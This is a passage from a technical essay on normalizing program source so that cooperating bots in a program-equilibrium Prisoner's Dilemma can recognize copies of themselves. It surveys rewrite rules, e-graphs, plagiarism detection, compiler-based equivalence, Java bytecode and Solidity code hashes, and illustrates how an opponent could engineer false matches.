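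Swapping the operands of `and` can change what a Python program does, even though "x and y" and "y and x" are equivalent in logic. Python evaluates the second operand only if the first is true, and programmers rely on this. The test `opp != "" and opp[0] == "#"` checks that the opponent's text isn't empty before looking at its first character. With the operands swapped, it raises an error on an empty text.

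One solution is to have two kinds of "and". *A Representation of Programs for Learning and Reasoning* (Looks and Goertzel, 2008) presents normal forms for programs, designed so that a learning system doesn't waste time on many versions of the same program. Its language has an ordinary `and`, whose operands can come in any order, and a sequential version called `andseq`, which works like Python's `and`. Actions that affect the outside world can appear only in `andseq`. A normalizer for Python could make the same distinction by sorting the operands of `and` only when it can show that both are comparisons that can't raise an exception.

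Rules like these are easy to get wrong. As printed, one of Looks and Goertzel's examples simplifies `and(x, x, y)` to `x`, which gives the wrong result when `x` is true and `y` is false. They presumably meant `and(x, y)`. With the printed rule, an opponent could write B's test twice, add `and False`, and still match B.

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so some of the familiar laws of arithmetic fail. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001 and `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. An opponent could put these lines above B's test:

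```
    if (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 != 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3):
        return D
```

The two sums differ, so the program always defects. A normalizer that regrouped sums would make both sides the same, evaluate the comparison as true, remove the `if` and get B. It can safely swap the two operands of a single floating-point addition, but not regroup three. Replacing `x == x` with `True` is also unsafe, because NaN ("not a number") isn't equal to itself. For constants, the normalizer can avoid the problem by computing each operation exactly as written, with the interpreter's own arithmetic. It also needs a size limit, since an opponent could submit `9**9**9`, a number with hundreds of millions of digits.

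### Termination

A normalizer that applies rules until none applies needs rules that eventually stop applying. The rule "replace `a == b` with `b == a`" always applies to its own output, so the normalizer would swap the operands forever. The sorting rule avoids this by swapping operands only when they are out of order. Two sensible rules can also loop together, as when one expands `n += 1` to `n = n + 1` and the other shortens it again.

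The usual way to prove termination is to find a quantity that every step reduces. Looks and Goertzel allow only simplifications that don't make a program larger, which helps but isn't enough, since swapping operands leaves the size unchanged. For the rules that turn V3, V4 and V5 into B, one can count the statements, the `!=` operators and the `not` operators, in that order. Removing an assignment lowers the first count. Expanding `!=` lowers the second without changing the first, although it raises the third. Exchanging branches lowers the third without changing the first two. Each step lowers one count without raising any earlier count, so these steps can't go on forever, even if later counts rise. Sorting changes none of the counts, but it moves the tree earlier in a fixed order of its finitely many possible arrangements.

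### Confluence

Several rules often apply to the same program. A set of rules is confluent if the choice between them never matters in the end, meaning that whenever different steps turn one program into two others, further steps can turn both into the same program. If the rules also terminate, every program has exactly one normal form.

Checking every possible sequence of steps would be hopeless. Newman's lemma, which Max Newman proved in 1942, makes it sufficient to check single steps. The rules are confluent if they terminate and any two programs reached from the same program in one step can be rewritten into a common program.

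To prove this, suppose some program has two different normal forms. Because the rules terminate, we can choose such a program p so that every other program reachable from it has only one. Let a and b be the programs reached by the first step from p towards each normal form. By assumption, a and b can both reach some program c. The normal form of c is therefore the only normal form of both a and b, so the two normal forms of p are the same after all.

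The lemma fails without termination. Suppose program 2 can become program 1 or program 3, and program 3 can become program 2 or program 4. Any two programs one step from the same program can still be rewritten to a common program, because 2 and 3 can each become the other. But program 2 can end as either program 1 or program 4, since both are final.

Here are two rules that are safe and terminate but are not confluent:

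- R1: replace `not a == b` with `a != b`.
- R2: replace `if not t: P else: Q` with `if t: Q else: P`.

R1 is the earlier rule for `!=` in reverse, which a designer might prefer because it makes programs shorter. Both rules apply to this version of B, which can be called W:

```
if not norm(opp) == norm(me): return D  else: return C
```

Applying R1 to W produces V5, and applying R2 produces B. Neither rule applies to V5 or B, so W has two normal forms. Reversing R1 again fixes this, because V5 then becomes W, and W becomes B. Another fix is to keep R1 and add a rule that turns V5 directly into B. Donald Knuth and Peter Bendix developed a general procedure that adds such rules wherever two rules conflict, although it doesn't always finish.

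If the platform gives both players the same `norm`, with the rules in a fixed order, a lack of confluence at worst causes missed matches. It is dangerous when the players have different versions of `norm` under the same name, for instance because each computer has its own copy of a library. Suppose player 1 submits W and has a version that tries R1 first, while player 2 submits B and has a version that tries R2 first.

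| | Normal form of W | Normal form of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's version | V5 | B | no match, so player 1's program defects |
| Player 2's version | B | B | match, so player 2's program cooperates |

Player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets 0, although both wrote honest programs and both normalizers contain the same safe rules. This is worse for player 2 than a missed match. If the rules are confluent and terminate, applying them in any order gives the same normal form, so the mismatch can't happen. When players include the normalizer in their own source code instead, the order of its rules is another difference between the two texts, and both programs defect unless the normalizer removes it too.

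### Equality saturation

Equality saturation avoids choosing an order for the rewrites by keeping every version of the program. Researchers developed it for compilers, where applying one optimization can prevent a better one. It stores the versions in a data structure called an e-graph, which groups equivalent expressions into classes. The parts of an expression are themselves classes, so a small e-graph can represent a very large number of programs.

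A rule in an e-graph adds the new version of an expression to the class of the old one and deletes nothing. The computer applies the rules until they produce no new expressions or equalities, at which point the e-graph is saturated. Two programs match if they are in the same class.

For B, suppose that R1 and R2 work in both directions, that the two sides of `==` can trade places, and that a double `not` cancels out. The saturated e-graph then has three classes of interest:

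```
T = { norm(opp) == norm(me),  norm(me) == norm(opp),  not F }
F = { norm(opp) != norm(me),  norm(me) != norm(opp),  not T }
P = { if T: return C else: return D,  if F: return D else: return C }
```

B, V3, V5 and W all belong to P, whatever order the computer applies the rules in. X would be `if T: return D else: return C`, which isn't in P. The unrestricted swapping rule would run forever in an ordinary normalizer, but it does no harm here because applying it a second time adds nothing new.

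The rules must work in both directions. If R1 and R2 ran only in their original directions, an e-graph that starts from V5 and B would never produce W, which connects them. The side conditions still matter just as much, because one false equality puts unequal expressions in the same class, along with any larger expressions that differ only in which of the two they contain.

Saturation can also take too long. If the rules allow sums to be reordered and regrouped, an e-graph needs a class for every subset of a sum's terms, which means more than a million classes for 20 different terms. Some sets of rules never saturate. Tools therefore stop at a limit, and the result may depend on the order of the rules or on which program came first. If each player runs the comparison separately, one may find a match that the other misses. The platform could avoid this by running the comparison once and giving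 both programs the result.

Ordinary e-graphs treat functions that differ only in variable names as different. De Bruijn indices help only partly, because they depend on where an expression appears. Slotted e-graphs, introduced in 2025, give each class a list of slots for the variables it contains, and each use of the class specifies what fills them. *Categorical E-Graphs for Lambda Calculi* (2025) explains that slotted e-graphs are meant to store terms such as a + b and c + d, which are the same up to renaming, as a single entity.

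In B, `norm(opp)` and `norm(me)` would therefore share a class with one slot, filled by `opp` in one case and `me` in the other. The test must not treat them as equal, or it would always succeed. *Typed Flexible-Arity Slotted E-Graphs* (2026) states explicitly that sharing a class doesn't imply that an expression has the same value for every choice of variables. Slotted e-graphs are still new, and researchers are trying other approaches. *Lifting E-Graphs* (2026), for instance, represents expressions with free variables as functions.

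### Programs that students wrote for the same task

B is a convenient example because each variant differs from it in one respect. The best evidence of how far such rules merge programs that people wrote independently comes from programming courses, where hundreds or thousands of students solve the same small problem.

Rivers and Koedinger (2013), in *Automatic Generation of Programming Feedback*, wanted to give students automatic hints based on what earlier students had done. To recognize when two students had written essentially the same program, they renamed the variables and then applied rewrite rules to the syntax tree. One of their examples is a program that converts a number from 0 to 51 into the name of a playing card:

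```
def intToPlayingCard(value):
    faceValue = value%13
    face = "23456789YJQKA"[faceValue]
    suitValue = (value-faceValue)%4
    suit = "CDHS"[suitValue]
    return face+suit
```

The only rule that has any effect after renaming copies each variable's value to the places that use it. This reduces the five statements to one:

```
return "23456789YJQKA"[v0%13] + "CDHS"[(v0-v0%13)%4]
```

The program mistakenly has a Y where the T for ten should be. To find the suit, most people would divide by 13 and drop the remainder. The student instead subtracts the remainder, which leaves 0, 13, 26 or 39, and then takes the remainder after division by 4, which happens to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The two methods agree for every card but not for larger numbers, so no rule that is safe for all inputs could merge them.

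Rivers and Koedinger tested their normalizer on students' final submissions to introductory problems. It cut the number of distinct programs by slightly over 50 percent for the average problem. Many normal forms still belonged to only one student, usually because that student took an unexpected approach or made an unusual mistake. Longer assignments had far more distinct programs.

A larger study, *OverCode* (Glassman, Scott and colleagues, 2015), used solutions to three problems from a 2012 online Python course. It describes a tool that groups similar solutions so that teachers can read them. The tool first standardizes the layout and removes comments. Then it runs every solution on the same test input and records the sequence of values that each variable takes. Variables with the same sequence get the same name, even in different programs. Finally, the tool groups solutions with the same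 set of lines, in any order.

The students had to raise a number to a power by repeated multiplication (iterPower), show the letters a player had guessed in hangman, and compute the derivative of a polynomial (compDeriv). With the sum-of-squares formula, the group sizes also give rough limits for P(match), the chance that two randomly chosen solutions match.

| Problem | Correct solutions | Groups | Largest group | Groups of one | Chance of a match |
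|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iterPower | 3,875 | 862 | 1,534 | 684 | 17 to 20% |
| hangman | 1,118 | 552 | 97 | 452 | at most about 5% |
| compDeriv | 1,433 | 1,109 | 22 | 959 | at most about 0.6% |

A typical solution to iterPower has five lines, like B. If the people who solved it had played the Prisoner's Dilemma, with these groups as their classes, their expected payoff would have been about 1.3 to 1.4. For the other two problems, it would have been barely above 1.

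*OverCode* also lets teachers add rewrite rules. In Glassman and colleagues' example, a rule that replaces `result = base * result` with `result *= base` merges the two largest iterPower groups, which have 1,534 and 374 solutions. The rule reduces the number of groups by only 6 percent, from 862 to 814, but because the two merged groups are so large, it raises the chance of a match by almost 8 percentage points and would add 0.15 to the expected payoff.

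Many of the remaining differences look trivial. Some students wrote `xrange` instead of `range`, and others wrote `result=1.000` instead of `result=1`. Merging the last two would not be entirely safe, because floating-point arithmetic makes very large answers inexact. Some groups of one contain an unnecessary line, which a rule for unused assignments might remove. All the figures come from beginners solving short Python exercises, so they may not carry over to experienced programmers who have agreed in advance on a program like B.

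*OverCode* makes assumptions that a player can't make. It ignores the order of lines without checking whether one depends on another, which is reasonable because every solution has already passed the course's tests. Here is another honest version of B:

```
def play(me, opp):
    move = D
    if norm(opp) == norm(me):
        move = C
    return move
```

An opponent can move the line `move = D` below the `if`, just before `return move`. The program then always defects, but it contains the same set of lines. *OverCode*'s test run might reveal the difference, since `move` changes from D to C in the original program and from C to D in the altered one. But if the test input is an opponent that doesn't match, `move` has only the value D in both programs, and *OverCode* puts them in the same group.

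### Normalization in plagiarism detection

Some people try to evade plagiarism detectors. JPlag, which universities use to compare students' programs, converts each program to a sequence of tokens that omits names and types, then looks for long stretches that two programs share. A program called Mossad defeats such detectors by inserting harmless statements into a copied program until no long shared stretches remain.

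Sağlam, Brödel and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Automatic Software Plagiarism via Token Sequence Normalization*, added a step to JPlag that removes inserted statements and puts independent ones in a fixed order. Each statement gets labels that amount to the side conditions in the table of rules:

- whether it does something besides changing variables, such as printing, in which case it is critical and has to stay;
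- whether other statements may move past it;
- which variables it reads and which it changes;
- whether it begins or ends a loop.

JPlag uses the labels to build a graph of which statements depend on which. It deletes every statement that can't affect a critical one, directly or through other variables. It then sorts the rest by distance from the start of the graph, so that a statement always comes after the ones it depends on, and breaks ties by token type.

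In one example, a program prints the squares of the numbers from 1 to 10. The copy has an unused variable called `debug`, and it increases the counter before printing each square instead of afterwards. JPlag deletes the unused variable. Printing the square and increasing the counter don't depend on each other, so JPlag puts them in its own order, and the two token sequences become identical.

Sağlam and colleagues tested the method on 1,115 Java programs from four student assignments and 285 disguised copies that they generated from them.

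| Disguise | Average similarity without normalization | With normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted statements | under 25% | over 99% for three assignments, over 96% for the fourth |
| Reordered statements | 90% or more | over 98% |
| Both | under 20% | over 95% |

Normalization hardly changed the similarity between unrelated programs. It added only 6 seconds to the time needed to compare all 434 programs for the largest assignment, each about 1,500 lines long.

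For a plagiarism detector, 96 percent is as good as 100, because a teacher will look at the pair either way. But B requires identical normal forms, and an average of 96 percent means at least some copies didn't return to exactly the same tokens as the original. The method may also work less well outside Java. Sağlam and colleagues expected it to carry over to other languages, since only the labelling step depends on the language. *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (2025) later tested it on inserted statements in Java and C++. The median similarity was between 97 and 100 percent for the Java assignments, but only 39 and 43 percent for the two C++ assignments.

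More fundamentally, these results don't show that the method would be safe for B, because a plagiarist keeps the program's behaviour and tries to avoid a match, while an opponent of B changes the behaviour and tries to get one. The experiments measure missed matches under attack but provide little evidence about false ones. JPlag's tokens omit the names C and D, so they don't distinguish B from X or Y. Its tie-breaking also works only because it ignores names. Two assignments with the same tokens are interchangeable for JPlag, but a normalizer for B would have to order them by their contents.

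Sağlam, Niehues and colleagues later addressed more thorough obfuscation in *Mitigating Obfuscation Attacks on Software Plagiarism Detectors via Subsequence Merging*. They join neighbouring matches instead of normalizing the programs, so a small gap no longer splits a match in two. This would be dangerous for B, because `return D` fits in a gap of a few tokens.

Maisch, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Same Same But Different*, return to normalization with a system called Nocte. It targets refactoring, reorganizing code without changing what it does, which the 2024 method wasn't designed to handle. Nocte works on a code property graph, which combines the syntax tree with information about the order in which statements run and the data they pass on. Maisch and colleagues report a significant improvement in detecting student programs that algorithms or AI systems had disguised. They also argue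 that ordinary clone detectors are insufficient for this work because they don't allow for people trying to deceive them.

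## Comparing compiled code

Writing rewrite rules for a normalizer partly repeats the work of compiler writers. An optimizing compiler already contains thousands of rules that replace code with faster code that does the same thing, and many programmers depend on those rules being right. A player could instead compile both programs with the same compiler and compare the results.

Python's standard compiler is little help, because it optimizes very little. It keeps V4's unused assignment and V5's negated test, and it even stores the names of local variables. Compilers for C do much more, so here is B in C:

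```
int play(const char *me, const char *opp) {
    if (norm(opp) == norm(me))
        return C;
    else
        return D;
}
```

In C, `==` would compare the addresses of two texts, not their contents, so we assume that the platform gives each normal form its own number, which `norm` returns. Cooperation (C) is 1 and defection (D) is 0.

### From source text to output

The parser discards V1's comment and blank lines. The compiler then translates the program into its intermediate representation. LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang (for C and C++), Rust and Swift, uses static single assignment form, or SSA, in which each variable receives its value at exactly one place in the code. If the programmer assigns to a variable more than once, the compiler splits it into numbered versions. For example, one honest version of B stores its move in a variable and changes it if the programs match:

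```
move = D                        move1 = D
if norm(opp) == norm(me):       if norm(opp) == norm(me):
    move = C                        move2 = C
return move                     move3 = phi(move2, move1)
                                return move3
```

On the right, `phi` marks a point where two paths meet. It takes the value `move2` if the program has just run the body of the `if`, and `move1` if it has not.

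SSA makes some rewrite rules, including inlining, much safer. In the earlier example of `old = move` followed by `move = D`, the first line becomes `old1 = move1` and the second becomes `move2 = D`. Replacing `old1` with `move1` is always right, since `move1` never changes.

Unused assignments are also easy to spot in SSA, because nothing refers to the variable they create. V4's `x` disappears at this stage. V2's new parameter name makes no difference either, since the compiler identifies values by their position and keeps names only for debugging. V5 still differs from B. In simplified notation, the two programs now look like this:

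```
B, V1, V2, V4                   V5
t1 = norm(opp)                  t1 = norm(opp)
t2 = norm(me)                   t2 = norm(me)
t3 = (t1 == t2)                 t3 = (t1 != t2)
if t3: r1 = 1                   if t3: r1 = 0
else:  r2 = 0                   else:  r2 = 1
return phi(r1, r2)              return phi(r1, r2)
```

Next comes optimization. The branches do nothing except pick a number, so the optimizer replaces the jump with a single instruction that chooses between two values. It turns V5's `!=` into `==` and exchanges the values. Finally, a choice between 1 and 0 is just the result of the test written as a number, so every program in the display ends as:

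```
t1 = norm(opp)
t2 = norm(me)
return (t1 == t2)
```

The version with `move` compiles to the same code. The impostor X becomes `return (t1 != t2)`, and Y, which defects in both branches, becomes `return 0`.

| Program | What happens to the difference |
|---|---|
| V1, comment and blank lines | disappears in parsing |
| V2, renamed parameter | disappears in SSA |
| V4, unused assignment | disappears in SSA |
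| V5, negated test, exchanged branches | disappears in optimization |
| V3, swapped operands | survives |
| V6, character-by-character loop | survives |
| V7, another language | usually survives |
| X and Y, impostors | survive, as they should |

V3 still compiles to different code because it calls `norm(me)` before `norm(opp)`. A compiler can't swap two calls unless it can prove that they have no side effects, and even then swapping them usually has no benefit. Compilers recognize and replace some common loops, such as those that copy a block of memory, but they normally leave V6's loop as a loop.

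Five of the eight versions of B now match, so two programmers who pick at random match with probability 28/64 and can expect a payoff of 1.88. This is less than the 2.19 from a few tree rewrite rules, because one of those rules sorted operands. A normalizer can sort operands in the syntax tree and then compile.

### Preferred forms

InstCombine, a part of LLVM that simplifies short sequences of instructions, changed V5's `!=` to `==`. It has many preferred forms. For example, it moves a constant to the right of an addition, writes `x - 5` as `x + (-5)` and replaces multiplication by 8 with a left shift of three bits. Later parts of the compiler have to recognize only one way of writing each operation.

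Compiler writers call this canonicalization, but it doesn't produce strictly canonical forms, since two equivalent programs may not end up the same. For example, InstCombine leaves two computed values in the order the programmer wrote them, so it would not sort V3's operands. It applies many rules only when no other code needs the intermediate result, because otherwise the rewriting would add work. Its rules also interact with those of other parts of the compiler, so the order in which those parts run can affect the output. LLVM's developers also change the preferred forms between releases.

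LLVM has a separate tool for comparing programs, the IR normalizer. It puts instructions in a more regular order where this is safe, and names each value after the operation that computes it and that operation's inputs, but it doesn't simplify the code. It is meant to help compiler developers see what has really changed between two versions of a program without having to sort through renumbered variables. If a player ran it after the optimizer, it would remove some differences in the order of independent instructions. It couldn't swap V3's two calls to `norm`, for the same reason the compiler can't.

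### Evidence from mutants

The best measurements of how many equivalent programs a compiler can match come from mutation testing. To assess a set of tests, researchers make many copies of a program, each with one small change, and count how many of these mutants the tests catch. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can catch them, and somebody has to identify them by hand.

Papadakis, Jia and colleagues (2015), in *Trivial Compiler Equivalence*, proposed compiling the original program and the mutant and checking whether the outputs are identical byte for byte. They tested this on 18 C programs for which other researchers had found 990 equivalent mutants by hand. Without optimization, gcc produced identical output for 10 percent of these mutants. Its basic optimization setting raised this to 29 percent, and either of the two stronger settings raised it only to 30 percent.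 Detection ranged from all nine equivalent mutants of a very small program to about 9 percent of those for Tcas, an aircraft collision-avoidance program.

Each of these mutants differs from its original by a single edit, and the compiler still missed 70 percent of them. But B's variants may be easier for the compiler. One of the mutant edits, for instance, replaces a variable with its absolute value. This makes no difference if the variable is never negative, but the compiler may be unable to prove that. Honest programmers rarely write such code, but they often negate a test or leave an unused variable behind.

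Papadakis and colleagues also made 129,161 mutants of six larger C programs, including the text editor Vim. Comparing the compiled code showed that 7 percent were equivalent to the original and another 21 percent duplicated other mutants. Compiling and comparing took less than three seconds per mutant, nearly all of it spent compiling.

Stronger optimization didn't always find more equivalent mutants. In one component of Vim, basic optimization found 88 percent of those that any setting found, while the two stronger settings found 61 and 63 percent. The study counted a mutant as equivalent if its compiled code matched the original's under at least one setting. A player could safely use the same test, because each match shows that two programs compute the same function. However, the test isn't a normalizer, because one program may match a second only under basic optimization, while the second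 matches a third only under strong optimization. The first and third then don't match under either setting. This can't happen with a single setting.

Kintis, Papadakis and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Trivial Mutant Equivalences via Compiler Optimisations*, repeated the experiment in Java with 196 known equivalent mutants of six programs. They used the standard Java compiler and Soot, a framework that can optimize its output. About 54 percent of the mutants compiled to the same code as the original program. The Java and C experiments used different programs and different kinds of edit, so the gap doesn't show that Java compilers are better at compiling equivalent programs to the same code.

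### Java bytecode

Java compilers produce bytecode, which is instructions for a virtual machine. The virtual machine does most of the optimizing while the program runs, so bytecode stays fairly close to the source. *An Experimental Comparison of Clone Detection Techniques using Java Bytecode* reports that comparing sequences of instructions works well for finding identical clones. The most successful measure was an edit distance, but B can't use that, for the same reason it can't use any other similarity threshold.

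Another approach is to turn the bytecode back into source code. In 2017, Ragkhitwetsagul and Krinke ran the clone detector NiCad on three Java projects, first on the original code and then on code they had compiled and decompiled. Both runs found 1,201 pairs of clones. Another 252 pairs appeared only in the original code and 74 only in the decompiled code, and all but one of these 326 were real clones. Some of the 74 had exchanged branches, like V5, or different kinds of loop. But compiling and decompiling can also make similar programs look less alike, as with the 252 pairs that NiCad lost, so Ragkhitwetsagul and Krinke recommended combining the results of both runs.

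Bytecode is harder to compare when the two programs come from different compilers. *Java Bytecode Normalization for Code Similarity Analysis* (Schott, Ponta and colleagues, 2024) reports that, across more than 300 popular projects, moving to the next compiler version could change 46 percent of the bytecode files. The paper's tool, jNorm, translates bytecode into Soot's intermediate representation, Jimple, applies common optimizations and rewrites the patterns that differ between compilers. It removed over 99 percent of the differences.

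jNorm did much worse on files from real software releases. Sharma, Baudry and Monperrus (2025), in *Canonicalization for Unreproducible Builds in Java*, studied published Java libraries that other people had tried to rebuild from source. If the rebuilt file is identical to the published one, then nobody has slipped malicious code in between. In practice, many honest rebuilds differ. Sharma and colleagues ran jNorm on 898 pairs of files with different bytecode. It produced identical output for 267 pairs, or 30 percent, left differences in 478 and crashed on 153.

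Schott and colleagues compiled everything on one machine and varied only the compiler, whereas the publishers and rebuilders used different machines and build procedures. Some of the remaining differences, such as file paths and dates in the bytecode, were unrelated to the program's logic. Others resembled the variants of B. In one library, the published code tested a negated condition first while the rebuilt code tested the positive one, and jNorm didn't swap the branches.

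Most of the 12,283 mismatched files in the study differed in other ways, such as the order of entries in a list or the name of the person who built the file. A Google tool that standardizes archives made 9.48 percent of the pairs identical. Sharma and colleagues raised this to 24.72 percent by adding rules for the most common Java differences, and to 26.89 percent by also counting the pairs that jNorm made identical. They warn that a carelessly written rule could hide a real difference and make a tampered file look genuine, which is the same danger as a false match.

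These low figures shouldn't worry a player much. People who check a published library have to accept whatever compiler its publisher used, but a platform that receives source code can compile both programs itself, with the same compiler version and settings. The problem returns if players submit compiled programs, or if each player runs the comparison on a different computer.

### Levels of binary equivalence

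The clone types have a counterpart for compiled code. Dietrich, White and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of Binary Equivalence for the Comparison of Binaries from Alternative Builds*, define four levels:

- Level 1: the files are identical.
- Level 2: they differ only in data that has no effect on execution, such as line numbers for a debugger, or in the order of their parts.
- Level 3: they may also use different instructions with the same meaning.
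- Level 4: they are similar, but need not be equivalent.

Equivalence at the first three levels must be transitive, so a normalizer can work at those levels. Level 4 doesn't require transitivity and includes similarity thresholds. *DALEQ* (2025), a later paper on Java bytecode, also rejects such thresholds as a test of equivalence.

Dietrich and colleagues compared 14,156 pairs of Java libraries that Google, Oracle, Red Hat and the original developers had built independently from equivalent source code. In 26.5 percent of the pairs, at least one compiled class differed. In just over half of the differing classes, the table of constants had the same entries in a different order. Comparing disassembled code, a readable listing of the instructions, reduced the share of mismatched pairs to 19.6 percent. Decompiling reduced it to 16.7 percent, and jNorm's most aggressive settings reduced it to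 13.7 percent. The decompiler and jNorm sometimes crashed, and treating a crash as a mismatch is sensible. The decompiler also gave slightly different results on a second computer. The same program must always have the same normal form, so the decompiler can't be used as a normalizer unless the platform runs it once for both players.

They then tested for false matches. They had one set of class pairs that should match, compiled from the same source in different ways, and others that should not, including pairs from before and after an incompatible library change or a security fix. The table gives the share of each set that each of four methods classified correctly.

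| Method | Same source | Incompatible change | Security repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disassembling | 54.5% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Decompiling | 58.9% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| jNorm, aggressive settings | 94.1% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Similarity hash, loose threshold | 77.8% | 42.8% | 17.3% |

The similarity hash did not distinguish the repaired code from the original for more than four fifths of the security repairs. A repair often changes only a few instructions, and an impostor often differs from B by only a few as well.

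jNorm did far better, but 99 percent isn't good enough for B. There were 14,384 pairs with incompatible changes, so jNorm misclassified about 140 of them, and nobody had designed those changes to fool it. An opponent needs only one. The disassembler's errors show what to look for. In one case, a constant had changed from 123 to 124, but the listing left out constants that the class itself didn't use. If a platform read each program's move from such a constant, a cooperator and a defector could have identical listings.

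Tools for comparing machine code often discard even more. *A Survey of Binary Code Similarity* (2019) counts 33 methods that normalize instructions, nine of which keep only the name of each instruction and ignore what it operates on. In an unoptimized build of B, the instructions for returning 1 and returning 0 differ only in that number, so these nine methods would match B with both X and Y.

### Comparing one build and running another

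A compiler's output can depend on things other than the program's logic. If debugging data is switched on, the output contains line numbers, so V1's extra lines prevent a match. C programs can insert the current line number or the time of compilation into their own code, and a program that contains the time may not match itself if the platform compiles it twice. *Compilation of Commit Changes within Java Source Code Repositories* (2024) describes how Java compilers number some generated parts by their position in the source file. Moving code can therefore change names elsewhere in the bytecode. The platform can avoid most of these missed matches by choosing the right settings or stripping the data afterwards.

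False matches are possible if the platform compares one build of a program but runs another. In C, an opponent can add these lines at the start of B's function:

```
#ifndef __OPTIMIZE__
    return D;
#endif
```

Clang and gcc define `__OPTIMIZE__` only when optimization is on. An optimizing build skips the added line and produces exactly B's code, but an unoptimized build always defects. The opponent could also write `if (sizeof(long) == 4) return D;`. A `long` is 8 bytes on 64-bit Linux, where the compiler deletes the line because the test is always false, but 4 bytes on Windows, where the program defects.

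Fixing the settings and the type of computer prevents both tricks, but it isn't enough if the platform optimizes the programs for the comparison and then runs the originals in an interpreter. The C standard leaves the result of some operations undefined, and an optimizer may assume that a program never performs them. Adding 1 to the largest possible `int` is one of these. An opponent can use it like this:

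```
//2147483647
int play(const char *me, const char *opp) {
    int n = atoi(me + 2);
    if (n + 1 < n)
        return D;
```

The rest is the same as B. Since `me` is the program's own source, `atoi` reads the number in the opening comment, which is the largest that a 32-bit `int` can hold. The optimizer assumes that `n + 1` doesn't overflow, so it deletes the test as always false, then deletes the unused `n`, which leaves B. But an interpreter that wraps on overflow, as the processor does, gets −2147483648 for `n + 1`, so the test succeeds and the program defects.

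Both results are correct because the standard allows them. The optimizer's output implements one permitted behaviour of the source code, and there may be others. Two programs with the same compiled code are therefore certain to behave alike only if the platform runs that compiled code.

As with other normal forms, running the compared code also prevents false matches caused by bugs in the normalizer, which here is the compiler. But not every normalizer produces code that can run. jNorm outputs Jimple, which the platform would first have to translate back into bytecode. *DALEQ* describes a tool called JavaBEPFix that produces normalized bytecode, but the tool's developers told Dietrich and colleagues that it isn't publicly available.

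### One representation for several languages

Clang and the Rust compiler both translate programs into LLVM's intermediate representation, so V7 can match B even if one is in C and the other in Rust. This works only if the Rust programmer writes the function almost as a C programmer would, with two plain memory addresses as inputs and a 32-bit number as output. Both compilers can then reduce the function to two calls and a comparison.

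Rust programmers don't normally write that way. They usually pass text as an address and a length, so `play` receives four values instead of two, and the compiled function handles them differently. The Rust compiler also changes function names unless the programmer tells it not to, and its bundled version of LLVM may differ from Clang's. Even when the machine code is the same, the intermediate representations may give the optimizer different information, such as which addresses can overlap, so a platform would do better to compare machine code.

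Critch's pair of programs, one in C++ and the other in Python, is much harder to match. In Python, the meaning of `==` depends on the objects being compared, which may define their own comparison. If a compiler can't determine their types, the code it produces has to call Python's runtime library, which selects the comparison when the program runs. The C++ program compares two numbers directly. The optimizer would have to prove that the library call always gives the same result as the direct comparison, which would require a great deal of information about Python.

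Java and Kotlin, which both run on the Java virtual machine, are closer to each other. They represent text the same way, and each can call functions written in the other. But where a Java programmer would call `equals`, Kotlin's `==` calls a helper function that first checks for null. The Kotlin compiler also adds checks on the parameters of public functions and attaches a description of the original Kotlin code to each class. A normalizer could remove these differences, but only with rules written for this pair of languages.

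A shared representation therefore helps most when the platform also specifies how programs receive texts and return moves. Programmers in C, C++ and Rust could follow such a convention without much trouble, though their code would be slightly unnatural.

### Solidity's metadata hash

Programs on the Ethereum blockchain, known as smart contracts, can already do what CliqueBot does. The blockchain stores each contract's compiled code, and any contract can obtain a hash of another's. In Solidity, the most widely used language for writing contracts, the central test takes one line:

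```
return opponent.codehash == address(this).codehash ? C : D;
```

This contract and a copy with an added comment defect against each other, even though compiled code contains no comments and their instructions are identical. By default, the Solidity compiler adds about 50 bytes to the end of the code, including the compiler's version and the hash of a metadata file. That file lists the compiler settings and a hash of every source file. A new comment changes the source file's hash, which changes the metadata file and its hash. The last bytes of the compiled code then change, and so does the code hash.

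The hash lets people check which source code a contract came from. Sourcify, a public service for this purpose, compiles submitted source code and compares the result with the code on the blockchain. In an exact match, everything is identical, including the metadata hash, so the submitted source must be the original, down to its comments and variable names. In a partial match, only the metadata hash differs, so the submitted source compiles to the same instructions, but its comments or names may differ from the original's.

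An exact match is better for someone who reads the source to decide whether to trust a contract, since misleading comments and names can do harm. B is better off with a partial match, because the metadata hash doesn't affect whether the opponent cooperates.

Players can get partial matching most simply by telling the compiler to leave out the metadata, but both must do so. Otherwise, a contract can copy its opponent's code, cut off the metadata and hash the rest. The last two bytes give the length of the metadata, so an opponent who writes the code by hand can put any number there and hide instructions in the part that B ignores. B is still safe, because the rest must be identical to B's own instructions, which run from the beginning and never jump into the metadata. A contract that uses its input to compute where to jump might not be safe. Cutting off the end also isn't enough for contracts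 that create other contracts, because their code contains the metadata hashes of those contracts in the middle.

Identical code doesn't guarantee identical behaviour on Ethereum, because each contract has its own storage, which the code hash doesn't cover. Some contracts do little more than forward every call to an address in storage, so two exact copies can do different things. If a version of B kept the values of its two moves in storage, an opponent could deploy the same code with the values swapped. The hashes would be equal, and the opponent would defect while B cooperated. Solidity also has `immutable` variables, whose values become part of the code when the contract is created. If the moves were kept there, swapping them would change the hash. But if programmers also stored harmless values such as the owner's address this way, two honest copies with different owners would no longer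 match.

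## Programs that read their own source text

A Solidity contract reads its own code hash from the blockchain, and B receives its own text from the platform as `me`. In some program games, each program receives only its opponent's text and has to rebuild its own, which it can do as a quine. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) assumes that programs have direct access to their own text, but adds that quines would give the same results. The choice matters more for a normalizing CliqueBot, because a program that gets its text from the platform can cause false matches if it reads that text carelessly, while a quine tends to cause missed matches.

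### Reading text only through the normalizer

Renaming a parameter of plain CliqueBot leaves it the same function of `me` and `opp`, but changes which text it recognizes and therefore how it plays. The same edit turns B into V2, but V2 uses its own text only to compute `norm(me)`, which is the same for both programs, so B and V2 choose the same move against every opponent.

This stops working if the program also looks at the raw text. Here is B with a length test, which can be called L:

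```
def play(me, opp):
    if len(me) > 1000:
        return D
    if norm(opp) == norm(me):
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

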